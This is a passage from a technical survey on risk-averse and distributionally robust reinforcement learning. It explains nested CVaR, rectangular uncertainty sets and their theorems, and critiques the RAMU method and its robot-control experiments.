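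Their method does not scale well. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the search recomputes the probabilities of the models at every node, which rules out complex priors. The navigation task has a horizon of only 10 steps, yet each episode took 200 to 260 seconds to compute. In every test episode, Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the same prior that the planner used. The tests therefore measure performance under the nominal distribution, and the claim that the method protects against a wrong prior is supported only by the mathematics.

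## Risk applied at every step and robust Markov decision processes

Planning for a fixed unknown model is hard because each step of a run is evidence about the later ones. Planning is much easier if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state separately, because then observing transitions from one state gives no information about another. The uncertainty set of such a robust MDP is called rectangular. Applying a coherent risk measure at every step of an ordinary MDP with known transition probabilities produces exactly this kind of problem, even if the designer never meant to model a wrong simulator.

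*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) traces rectangularity to economic research on aversion to unknown probabilities. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (Achab and Neu, 2021) credits Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui with 2005 papers in which an adversary picks the next-state probabilities independently for each state and action. The sets of probabilities that allow this are called sa-rectangular. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues studied s-rectangular sets, which satisfy a weaker condition in which the adversary's choices are independent across states but may be linked across actions in the same state. Grand-Clément refers readers to a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński for the literature on nested risk in MDPs.

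### The uncertainty set inside a risk measure

Write $P_0$ for the nominal transition model and $v(s)$ for an estimate of the cost still to come from state $s$. An ordinary Bellman operator improves this estimate by finding the action with the lowest expected value of the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Nested risk puts a risk measure $\rho$ in place of the expectation:

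$$(Tv)(s) = \min_a \ \rho\big(c(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big), \qquad s' \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

Only the next state $s'$ is random here, so the risk envelope of $\rho$ contains reweightings of the next-state probabilities and nothing else. Substituting the dual representation gives

$$(Tv)(s) = \min_a \ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[c(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman operator of a robust MDP with a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for each state and action. For CVaR, the set is

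$$\mathcal{P}_{sa} = \Big\{ p : 0 \le p(s') \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} P_0(s' \mid s,a) \text{ for every } s', \ \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1 \Big\}.$$

Suppose an action leads to next states with losses of 0, 5 and 20, including discounted future losses, and nominal probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The mean loss is 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can raise the last two probabilities tenfold, to 0.8 and 0.2, for an expected loss of 8. An action with a certain loss of 3 is worse on average but better under nested CVaR. Computing the update only requires sorting the next states by loss and, starting with the worst, giving each as much probability as the adversary is allowed until the total reaches 1.

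Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, proved that the lowest nested risk any policy can achieve over whole runs equals the lowest worst-case expected total cost in a game against nature. The result holds for finite and infinite horizons, under technical conditions that allow general state spaces and unbounded costs. In the game, the controller picks an action, and nature responds with a distribution from the risk envelope. Because nature moves after the action, it cannot change the probabilities with which a randomised policy picks actions, whereas a reweighting of whole runs could.

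Nested risk also uses the same set of transition models for every policy, because the nominal model and $\alpha$ determine $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ independently of the policy. The policy with the lowest nested risk therefore has the best worst-case performance over that set.

### Convergence and stationary policies

To solve the problem, one starts from any estimate $v$ and applies $T$ repeatedly. This works because $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Then:

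1. The loss inside the risk measure is at most $\gamma d$ higher with $v$ than with $w$, whatever the next state is.
2. By monotonicity and translation invariance, its risk is at most $\gamma d$ higher.
3. This holds for every action, so it also holds for the minimum over actions.
4. The same argument with $v$ and $w$ exchanged shows that $Tv$ and $Tw$ differ by at most $\gamma d$.

Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $T$ leaves exactly one estimate $v^*$ unchanged, and each update multiplies the distance to it by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, 135 updates reduce the largest error at least a thousandfold.

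The argument uses neither convexity nor positive homogeneity. Bäuerle and Glauner show that with bounded costs the method also works for risk measures that are not coherent, including value-at-risk. But a nested value-at-risk has no dual representation, so it gives no bound on expected cost under other transition models. Dynamic programming therefore needs only the two least controversial axioms, but the deployment guarantee needs all four, so a designer cannot infer the guarantee from the algorithm's convergence.

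Once $v^*$ is known, choosing a minimising action in each state gives a stationary policy, one that uses the same rule at every step and ignores the past. Its nested risk is $v^*$, and no other policy has a lower one. A policy with memory cannot improve the guarantee even if the true transition model stays fixed throughout the run. Grand-Clément proves this for sets of models that are sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex, by showing that some pair $(\pi^*, P^*)$ exists where $P^*$ is a worst model for $\pi^*$ and $\pi^*$ is a best policy for $P^*$. With the model fixed at $P^*$, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so memory does not help. Every policy therefore has at least as high a cost under $P^*$ as $\pi^*$ does, and the cost of $\pi^*$ is no higher under any other model in the set.

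This seems to conflict with the robot that could identify a dry or wet floor by trying a gait. The difference lies in the set of models. Call each loss of 2 a slip and treat it as part of the next state, so that the floor determines the transition probabilities. Over the same 20 steps:

| Models in the set | Best worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|
| A dry floor and a wet floor | 1 |
| The smallest convex s-rectangular set containing both | 20 |
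| The smallest sa-rectangular set containing both | 40 |

With only the two original floors, the best policy picks its first gait by a coin flip and switches after a slip, for an expected loss of 1 on either floor. The s-rectangular set adds a floor on which each gait slips half the time, and experience there does not help. The sa-rectangular set includes a floor on which both gaits always slip, unlike either original floor. Nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ also gives 40. If both floors are equally likely, each gait slips with probability 0.5 in the averaged model, and nested CVaR doubles this to 1, so every step is a slip. The stationary policy is optimal for the larger set, but most of its worst-case loss comes from models the designer never had in mind.

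### A guarantee for one fixed deployment

Let $v^\pi(s_0)$ be the nested CVaR of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state, and let $\hat P$ be the transition model at deployment. Suppose that, at every state and action $\pi$ can reach, no transition is more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable under $\hat P$ as under $P_0$. Then the expected total discounted cost of $\pi$ under $\hat P$ is at most $v^\pi(s_0)$, because at each update the adversary maximizes over a set of expectations that includes the one under $\hat P$. The same bound holds if the transition probabilities change during the run, as long as they always satisfy this condition.

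Allowing such changes does not loosen the bound over an infinite horizon. Grand-Clément shows that, for any stationary policy and any compact s-rectangular set, one fixed model in the set attains the worst case from every starting state. The adversary's problem is itself an ordinary MDP, in which the actions are choices of transition probabilities, and it too has an optimal stationary policy. Over a finite horizon, the worst transition probabilities may depend on how many steps remain.

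This guarantee covers a single robot with its own fixed parameters, and nobody has to assign that robot a probability in advance. EPOpt's guarantee did not cover this case. The difference is that the set now contains transition models instead of distributions over simulators. For example, if a robot slips with probability 0.02 per step in the nominal model, then at $\alpha = 0.1$ the guarantee covers any single robot whose slip probability is at most 0.2, provided the rest of its model is also inside the set.

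However, a transition with nominal probability zero has probability zero in every model in the set. In a deterministic simulator every transition has probability 0 or 1, so the set contains only the simulator, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Nested risk then gives the same policy as ordinary planning and no protection against errors in the simulator. To get any, the designer has to add noise, and the form of the noise determines which errors the guarantee covers. Adding noise to a robot's motors produces a set of models with different motor behaviour, but that set may not include a model in which a person walks into the robot's path.

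### Ten steps that can fail

The usual complaint is that nested risk is too conservative because it assumes bad luck at every step. To see when this is true, suppose each of ten steps fails independently with probability 0.01, with no discounting and $\alpha = 0.1$. The table compares several losses and adds a longer run of 100 steps.

| Loss | Nominal mean | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
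| 1 if at least one of ten steps fails | 0.096 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 1 if all ten steps fail | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-19}$ |
| Number of failures in ten steps | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of failures in 100 steps | 1 | 10 | 3.0 |

For the first loss, nested CVaR raises the failure probability at each step to 0.1, which gives $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Static CVaR averages the loss over the worst tenth of runs. Since 9.6 per cent of runs contain a failure, almost all of this tenth consists of failed runs, and the value is $0.096/0.1 \approx 0.96$. Nested CVaR is therefore less conservative here. For the second loss, nested CVaR is a billion times higher than static CVaR, although both values are tiny.

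Neither measure dominates because neither set of reweightings contains the other. Under nested CVaR, the factors of ten at each step multiply, so a run with ten failures can become $10^{10}$ times as probable as under the nominal model. Under static CVaR, a whole run can become at most ten times as probable. This excludes a deployment in which every step fails with probability 0.1, because a run with two failures is then about 47 times as probable.

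But static CVaR doesn't limit each step separately. If the adversary makes success at a step less probable than it was in training, and the step succeeds, the factor for the run falls below 1, so a later step can have a larger factor. In the static worst case for "at least one failure", the failure probability is 0.1 at the first step, 0.11 at the second if the first succeeded, and about 0.68 at the tenth if all the earlier ones succeeded. Nested CVaR excludes this deployment because it limits the failure probability to 0.1 at every step.

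Every nested value in the table is the expected loss in a deployment where each step fails with probability 0.1. Whether nested CVaR is too conservative depends on whether this deployment is plausible. If worn parts or a wrong simulator could raise the failure rate tenfold for an entire run, then 10 is the right value for 100 steps, and the static value of 3.0 is too low. If the engineer knows that the failure rate is 0.01 and only wants to limit the damage from unlucky runs, 10 is much too high.

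Choosing $\alpha$ differently for the two measures would probably help. In static CVaR, $\alpha$ is the share of bad runs the designer wants to average. In nested CVaR, $1/\alpha$ is better understood as the largest factor by which a transition probability might be wrong. If tests show that this factor is at most 2, the designer can use $\alpha = 0.5$. The nested CVaR is then about 0.18 for at least one failure in ten steps and 2 for the number of failures in 100 steps.

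Even with a carefully chosen $\alpha$, a rectangular set can be too conservative because it allows all transition probabilities to be at their worst simultaneously. For example, a robot's motor may be either too strong or too weak, so the robot fails more often on slopes or more often on flat ground, but not both. A rectangular set still includes models in which it fails more often on both.

### When the losses become known

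As in the earlier example with two coin flips, the nested value also depends on when the losses become known. In the table, the planner learns after each step whether it failed. If it instead learns all the outcomes together at the end, there is only one random event to reweight, so the nested value equals the static one. For "at least one failure" it rises from 0.65 to 0.96, and for the number of failures in 100 steps it falls from 10 to 3.0.

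This can create a strange incentive to avoid or seek information. Suppose an agent can choose, before the 100 steps begin, to suppress all interim reports, which affect neither its later actions nor how often failures occur. An agent minimizing the nested objective would still accept an extra loss of almost 7 to suppress them. For the loss "at least one failure", it would accept an extra loss to receive them.

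The length of a time step matters for the same reason. Suppose a day's loss is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 1.75. If the designer divides the day into 100 independent steps, each with standard deviation 0.1, every step contributes about 0.175 and the nested CVaR is about 17.5. The day's total loss has the same distribution as before, but the set now includes models in which every step drifts toward higher loss. The same $\alpha$ therefore covers very different amounts of model error at different step lengths.

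Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk is the only nested measure of this kind whose value depends solely on the distribution of the total. Among coherent measures, this leaves only the mean and the maximum.

### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

The Bellman operator takes the worst case at each state separately. If the uncertainty set links the states, it may contain no single model that combines all of these worst cases.

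Suppose a run starts in state A or state B with equal probability and lasts one step. In A the cost is 1 with probability $q$, and in B it is 1 with probability $1 - q$, where $q$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever $q$ is, the expected cost is $\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}(1-q) = \frac{1}{2}$. The Bellman operator sets $q$ separately in each state, to 1 in A and 0 in B, which gives a worst-case cost of 1. This is the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original uncertainty set.

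Grand-Clément proves that this limitation is general. For a compact uncertainty set, the Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for every cost function, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the set's convex hull is s-rectangular. The main step of the proof is close to the example. If the equation is always correct, then for any costs a single model must be worst at all states. If the convex hull is not rectangular, some point of its rectangular extension lies outside the hull, and a plane separates that point from the hull. This plane defines costs for which no model in the set is worst at all states.

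A second theorem shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set is s-rectangular exactly when, for every choice of costs and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting state. Without s-rectangularity, the best policy can depend on the starting state even after that state no longer affects the remaining cost.

A designer can still apply the Bellman operator to a non-rectangular set. Doing so enlarges the set to a rectangular one that contains it, so the resulting value is a valid upper bound on the worst-case cost. But the bound may be loose, and minimising it may select the wrong policy. The bound is exact if the transition model can change at every step and the adversary sees the current state before choosing it. Rectangularity is then a fair description of the deployment, for example when the wind around a drone changes from moment to moment,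 but it poorly describes a manufacturing error that affects every movement of the same robot.

### Tractable sets that are not rectangular

The theorems require a method that works for every cost function, so restricting the costs can make other sets tractable. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities at all states are mixtures of a few shared factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Such a set can describe a common cause, like one disease process that affects patients in several states of health. Grand-Clément reports that dynamic programming solves these problems when the immediate cost does not depend on the next state. The worst-case value is then the same as for the sa-rectangular extension. The problem becomes NP-hard when costs depend on the next state.

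In an ordinary MDP, replacing such costs with their averages would make no difference. Here the average cost depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the replacement makes the costs uncertain too, and this uncertainty is linked to the uncertainty about the transitions.

Another approach, the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model, lets only a limited number of transitions deviate from the nominal model during a run. This addresses the complaint about bad luck at every step, but it links the states, because each deviation leaves fewer for later. Adding the number of past deviations to the state solves this problem. The more general k-rectangular sets need at most $k$ versions of each original state, one for each way the past can restrict the adversary's remaining choices.

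This works only if the policy can observe the transition probabilities that the adversary used, not just the next state. If a part with a nominal failure probability of 0.01 fails, the policy has to know whether this was ordinary bad luck or one of the permitted deviations. The number $k$ can also be very large, and Grand-Clément notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

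Achab and Neu used a different method to obtain a set outside all of these classes. Their algorithm splits the distribution of future outcomes for each state and action into a worse and a better part, with fixed probabilities, and stores one number for each part. After each update, it reduces the distribution to two numbers by averaging the worst fraction and the rest separately, so the first number is a CVaR. They show that evaluating a policy this way is equivalent to solving a robust MDP in which every state has a worst-case and a best-case version. Storing two numbers takes twice the memory of ordinary dynamic programming.

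Rectangularity is not needed if the transition probabilities are known and only the costs are uncertain. The expected total cost is the sum of the costs of each state and action, weighted by how often the policy uses them. These frequencies do not depend on the unknown costs, so one can optimise them directly against the worst cost function in the set, even when the costs at different states are linked.

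## Risk-averse model uncertainty for safe reinforcement learning

EPOpt needs hundreds of simulators with different physics, which an engineer with data from a single machine does not have. Nested risk needs only one transition model, but it covers only transitions that have positive probability in that model. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) proposed RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), a compromise between the two. RAMU collects data in one environment, generates variations of each observed transition and applies a risk measure across the variations at every step. It also keeps a safety limit separate from the task, so the guarantee covers both task performance and safety.

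### A safety budget with uncertain transitions

In a constrained MDP, every action has a safety cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a task loss $\ell(s,a)$. For a walking robot, the safety cost might be 1 in each step in which a joint moves too fast. Write $J_{p,\ell}(\pi)$ and $J_{p,c}(\pi)$ for the expected total discounted loss and safety cost of a policy $\pi$ under the transition model $p$. Safe reinforcement learning usually means solving

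$$\min_\pi J_{p,\ell}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B$$

for one model $p$ and a fixed budget $B$. A policy that spends its whole budget in training can exceed it after a small change in the physics.

RAMU replaces $p$ with a distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ over next-state probabilities for each state and action. The distributions at different states and actions are independent, which is the rectangularity assumption again. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the risk-adjusted safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies

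$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \, \rho_{p \sim \mu_{s,a}}\Big( E_{s' \sim p,\ a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] \Big).$$

The expectation averages over randomness within one model, and the risk measure $\rho$ applies only across models. Replacing $c$ with $\ell$ in the same recursion gives the risk-adjusted task loss.

Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.02 in every candidate model. RAMU then uses a crash probability of 0.02, whatever $\rho$ is. If the crash probability is instead 0 in half of the models and 0.04 in the other half, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ across models uses 0.04. Nested CVaR over next states would use 0.04 in both cases, because it does not distinguish a known risk from an uncertain one.

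### Distortion risk measures

RAMU allows any coherent distortion risk measure. A function $g$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ defines such a measure, where $g(u)$ is the total weight on the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes. It never decreases, and $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. If there are $n$ equally likely outcomes in order from worst to best, outcome $i$ has weight

$$w_i = g\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big) - g\Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big).$$

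The mean has $g(u) = u$, and CVaR has $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$. A distortion risk measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave, which means that a worse outcome never has less weight than an equally likely better one. Value-at-risk is also a distortion risk measure, but it is not coherent, because its $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\alpha$ and so is not concave.

In their experiments, Queeney and Benosman used the Wang transform,

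$$g_\eta(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\eta = 0$ this is the mean, and a larger $\eta$ puts more weight on bad outcomes. For a normally distributed loss, the Wang transform equals the mean plus $\eta$ standard deviations. Their choice of $\eta = 0.75$ is fairly mild, since for a normal loss it gives the same value as CVaR at $\alpha \approx 0.53$.

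With five equally likely outcomes and $\eta = 0.75$, the weights from worst to best are 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. In the earlier example with five models, policy A (losses 0, 2, 4, 8 and 14) scores 9.1 and policy B (losses 12, 6, 5, 3 and 2) scores 8.1. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ gave 11 and 9, so B is better under both measures.

The risk envelope of a coherent distortion risk measure contains every distribution under which each set of outcomes with nominal probability $u$ has probability at most $g(u)$. For the Wang transform with $\eta = 0.75$, a nominal probability of 0.2 can rise to 0.46, 0.01 to 0.057, and one in a million to about 31 in a million. This factor grows without limit as outcomes get rarer. But $g(u)$ is below 1 whenever $u$ is, so the envelope never includes the distribution that puts all its probability on model 5, however large $\eta$ is. CVaR's envelope includes that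 distribution when $\alpha$ is 0.2 or less. CVaR is therefore a better choice than the Wang transform for a designer worried about one particular model.

### The claimed equality and its proof

The main theorem of Queeney and Benosman equates the RAMU problem with

$$\min_\pi \ \sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{U}} E_{p \sim \beta}\big[J_{p,\ell}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{U}} E_{p \sim \beta}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big] \le B.$$

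Here $\beta$ is a distribution over transition models, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions that reweight each $\mu_{s,a}$ within the risk envelope. The formula applies when the loss and cost use the same risk measure, as they do in the experiments. Two different measures would require two such sets. The distribution that is worst for the task loss need not be worst for the safety cost.

For the safety cost, the proof goes as follows:

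1. Positive homogeneity lets one move $\gamma$ inside the risk measure, and translation invariance lets one move $c(s,a)$ inside. The risk measure then acts on the ordinary Bellman target, $c(s,a) + \gamma E[Q(s',a')]$, which is random only because $p$ is.
2. The dual representation turns the risk measure into a supremum over reweightings $\beta_{s,a}$ of $\mu_{s,a}$.
3. The result is a worst-case Bellman operator. It is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which is $Q$.
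4. The adversary may choose $\beta_{s,a}$ separately at each state and action. One can therefore combine the choices into a product distribution $\beta$ and write $Q$ as a worst case over such distributions.
5. Averaging over starting states and first actions gives the constraint. The same steps with $\ell$ give the objective.

In the fourth step, $E_{p \sim \beta}[J_{p,c}(\pi)]$, taken literally, is the average cost of running the policy from start to finish in a single transition model drawn from $\beta$. But the recursion for $Q$ applies the risk measure to a new draw of the model at every time step. The two can differ when a run returns to a state and action it has already visited.

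### Models redrawn at every step

The worst-case Bellman operator in the proof comes from work on distributionally robust MDPs, including a paper by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor. In a distributionally robust MDP, the transition model is random, and the designer knows only a set of distributions it might follow. In the version Grand-Clément describes, a new model is drawn independently at every step, and the decision-maker does not see it.

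In this setting the spread of the distribution has no effect on expected cost. Let $P^t$ be the random model at step $t$ and $\bar P^t$ its mean. Apart from the starting and action probabilities, which do not depend on the draws, the probability of a run is

$$E\Big[\prod_t P^t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big] = \prod_t E\big[P^t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big] = \prod_t \bar P^t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t),$$

because the draws are independent. Every run is as probable as it would be under the mean models, so the expected cost is also the same.

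Grand-Clément uses this to reduce the problem to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of the mean transition models of all the allowed distributions. This set is s-rectangular if the distributions are products across states. If it is also compact and convex, the earlier results for s-rectangular sets apply, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its distribution between steps.

The reduction also shows that two different ambiguity sets can be equivalent. Suppose a transition has probability $q$, where $q$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ lets the adversary raise the chance of either value from 0.5 to 0.625, so the mean of $q$ ranges from 0.375 to 0.625. Another ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.125 from the original. This distance is the smallest average change in $q$ needed to turn one distribution into the other. The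 Wasserstein set includes distributions in which $q$ is sometimes 0.25 or 0.7, which no reweighting of 0 and 1 can produce. But its means also range from 0.375 to 0.625, so the two sets give the same worst-case costs if $q$ is redrawn at every step.

### A state that the robot may not leave

Now suppose a robot starts in a state with a safety cost of 1 per step. It stays there with probability $q$ at each step and otherwise moves to a state with no further cost. Again $q$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the robot either recovers immediately or never does. The discount factor is 0.9.

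For a fixed $q$, the expected cost is $1/(1 - 0.9q)$. The RAMU recursion with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ uses the worst mean, $q = 0.625$, and gives

$$Q = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.625 \, Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5625} \approx 2.29.$$

If nature draws $q$ only once, the cost is 1 when $q = 0$ and 10 when $q = 1$. The mean cost is 5.5, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ is $0.625 \times 10 + 0.375 \times 1 \approx 6.63$. With a budget of 3, the policy looks safe under RAMU, but a fleet of such robots would average a cost of 5.5 even if the nominal distribution over $q$ were exactly right.

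The gap widens as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99, the value used in RAMU's experiments, the recursion gives 2.62, while the mean cost when $q$ is drawn once is 50.5.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the robot incurs no cost while it stays in the first state and a single cost of 1 in the step after it leaves. The table compares both versions at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Safety cost | Redrawn at every step: mean | Redrawn at every step: worst case, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Drawn once: mean | Drawn once: worst case, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
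|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in the state | 1.82 | 2.29 | 5.5 | 6.63 |
| 1 after leaving the state | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

A robot with $q = 1$ never leaves its state, so it never incurs the costs that come from leaving. If $q$ is redrawn at every step, every robot eventually leaves. The RAMU value is therefore too low for dangers that come from getting stuck and can be too high for dangers that come from leaving a safe state.

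The theorem's equality holds when $E_{p \sim \beta}$ means that nature redraws the model at every step. If it means one draw per run, the equality is false in general. It still holds when no run can visit the same state-action pair twice, because each factor in the probability of a run is then a separate independent draw. Including the time step in the state prevents repeat visits, but nature must then draw the models for different times independently, which amounts to redrawing the model at every step.

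The independence assumption is just as unrealistic in a continuous state space, even though a robot with continuous positions and velocities almost never returns to exactly the same state. The assumption treats the model errors at two nearly identical states as separate draws, but a torso that is too long causes almost the same error at both.

If a machine's physics is fixed and its transition probabilities belong to the set of mean models at every state and action, its expected safety cost is still at most the RAMU value, by the argument for nested risk. In the example, the set contains every fixed $q$ between 0.375 and 0.625, but neither of the designer's two original models, $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. Leaving out $q = 0$ is harmless here because its expected safety cost is lower. To cover $q = 1$, the designer needs $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less, which raises the RAMU value to 10, so the policy correctly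 fails the budget of 3.

A designer who expects a fleet of slightly different robots probably wants the kind of guarantee EPOpt gives, but RAMU's is easier to compute because it assumes that a new model is drawn independently at every step.

### Five variations of one observed transition

To run RAMU, a designer needs samples from $\mu_{s,a}$. Queeney and Benosman generate them from ordinary training data:

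1. Run the current policy in the training environment and store each state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, with the loss and the safety cost.
2. For each stored transition in a batch, draw five random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_5$ whose coordinates are uniform between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.
3. Compute five altered next states $\tilde s_i = s + (s' - s)(1 + x_i)$, coordinate by coordinate.
4. At each altered state, draw an action $a_i$ from the policy and compute the target $c(s,a) + \gamma Q(\tilde s_i, a_i)$.
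5. Sort the five targets from worst to best and average them with the weights $w_i$. Do the same separately for the task loss.
6. Train two neural networks, the critics, to predict these weighted averages, and update the policy as in ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

The third step changes each coordinate's movement by up to 20 per cent, and by 10 per cent on average. A joint that turned 10 degrees in training turns between 8 and 12 degrees in the variations. This scale is the same for all coordinates and requires no knowledge of the robot's physics. But a coordinate that did not move in the data does not move in the variations either, so they do not include a sideways push on a robot that was only moving forwards.

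The method finds the worst reweighting of five numbers by sorting them and giving the largest weight to the largest number, so it doesn't need an adversary. Other robust methods train a second network to find bad disturbances, or search over simulators, and both make training less stable or more computationally demanding.

The implementation differs from the theory in two ways that push in opposite directions. In the theory, one first averages over the next states within each model and then applies the risk measure across models. The algorithm starts from a single observed next state, applies the risk measure to the variations around it, and averages over observed next states only later, as the critic trains. Convexity implies that

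$$\rho_x\big(E_{s'}[Y(s',x)]\big) \le E_{s'}\big[\rho_x(Y(s',x))\big],$$

where $Y(s',x)$ is the target after observing $s'$ and applying variation $x$. The algorithm's value is therefore at least as high as the theoretical one. For example, suppose there are two equally likely next states and two equally likely variations. At the first next state the variations lead to losses of 0 and 4, and at the second to 4 and 0. Each variation has an expected loss of 2, so the theoretical value is 2. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ around each observed next state is 4, so the algorithm's value is 4. The difference disappears if the environment is deterministic, because there is then only one next state. The random action $a_i$ has a similar effect, since the sorting also treats an unlucky action as if it came from a bad model.

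Sampling only five variations makes the algorithm less risk-averse, because five draws often miss the worst ones. The critic averages over many such batches, but this does not remove the error. For targets that are normally distributed across variations, the exact Wang transform at 0.75 adds 0.75 standard deviations to the mean, while the weighted average of five samples adds only about 0.54.

One can say exactly which risk measure the five samples estimate on average. If a set of variations has probability $u$, the number of samples that fall in it has a binomial distribution. Averaging $g$ over this distribution gives a new distortion function,

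$$g_5(u) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{5}{k} u^k (1-u)^{5-k} g\Big(\frac{k}{5}\Big).$$

This function is still concave, so the objective remains coherent and has its own risk envelope. But the weight on the worst tenth of variations falls from 0.30 to 0.21, and the weight on the worst hundredth falls from 0.057 to 0.023. No set of variations can become more than about 2.3 times as probable as in the nominal distribution, because the largest weight on any one of the five samples is 0.46, compared with 0.2 under equal weighting. Even an algorithm that always used the worst of the five samples could not exceed a factor of 5, so using CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ with five samples falls far short of the theoretical factor of 100.

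In the experiments, larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. This makes sense if moderate disturbances matter most in these tasks, but larger samples could help in a system with rare, severe failures.

### Five control tasks

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright. In the other four, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each have to walk in one task and run in another. To be safe, the cart must stay within a range of positions, the walker must keep its joint velocities low, and the four-legged robot must keep its joint angles small. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy may be unsafe in at most 100 of them.

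Every method used the same underlying algorithm, which improves task performance when the estimated safety cost is within the budget and reduces that cost otherwise. Training took 1 million steps with each of five random seeds. In the tests, the pole's length varied by up to 25 per cent in either direction, the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to 50 per cent, and the length of the walker's torso by up to two thirds. Each policy ran ten times in each test environment.

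In the table, task loss is the negative of the reward, scaled so that standard safe training scores −1.00. Safety cost is scaled so that standard training scores 1.00.

| Training | Constraint met | Task loss | Safety cost | Extra needs in data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | −1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| RAMU, Wang transform at 0.75 | 80% | −1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| RAMU, mean | 74% | −1.05 | 0.67 | None |
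| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | −1.14 | 0.72 | Simulator |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | −1.02 | 1.02 | Simulator |
| Adversarial training | 82% | −1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |

Most of the gain over standard training comes from the altered next states. With the plain mean across variations, they raise the share of policies that meet the constraint from 51 to 74 per cent, and the Wang transform adds another 6 points. The Wang transform has a clearer effect on the average safety cost, which falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The 6 points are weak evidence for risk aversion, because each method has only 25 independently trained policies, five for each task, and the summary percentages have no error bars.

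Domain randomisation did well when training varied the same parameter as the test. When trained on the middle half of that parameter's tested range, it met the constraint in 76 per cent of cases and had the best task performance. When training varied a different parameter, such as the pole's mass instead of its length, it was hardly better than standard training. In four of the five tasks, RAMU with the Wang transform met the constraint at least as often as both versions of domain randomisation. It did so without information about which parameter would change, which is an advantage when nobody knows what will differ at deployment.

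Overall, adversarial training met the constraint about as often as RAMU. In this method, a second policy designed to raise the safety cost chooses the actions 5 per cent of the time during training. Adversarial training was safer on the two tasks with the four-legged robot, and RAMU was safer on the other three. On a physical robot, the second policy's harmful actions could cause damage, while RAMU alters only stored data.

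The tests are evidence for the method, but the theorem probably covers few or none of them. In a deterministic simulator, each next state is a single point, and a longer torso moves it to a different point. RAMU's variations have a continuous distribution, so, as with EPOpt's simulators, no reweighting can put all the probability on one point. For the same reason, the set of environments the theorem covers does not, strictly speaking, include the unmodified training environment.

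The bound also holds under a weaker condition, that the expected future cost under the true physics is no higher than the risk-adjusted value at every state and action. If the future cost is linear in the next state and depends on only one coordinate, the exact Wang transform covers a constant harmful change of about 8 per cent in that coordinate. If the cost depends equally on 16 coordinates, the transform covers a simultaneous harmful change of only about 2 per cent in each. Independent variations in many coordinates mostly cancel out, but a wrong torso length can shift many coordinates in a harmful direction at every step.

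The theorem's constraint also differs from what the algorithm checks in training and what the tests measure. The theorem bounds the expected discounted cost from the starting states. In training, the algorithm checks the constraint on states from its stored data, using a critic that may be inaccurate, and the tests count unsafe steps without discounting. Because the theorem bounds only the expected cost, individual runs can still exceed the budget. Queeney and Benosman list this definition of safety as a limitation, along with the user's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$. A constraint on the average over runs is wrong for systems that must never enter certain states.

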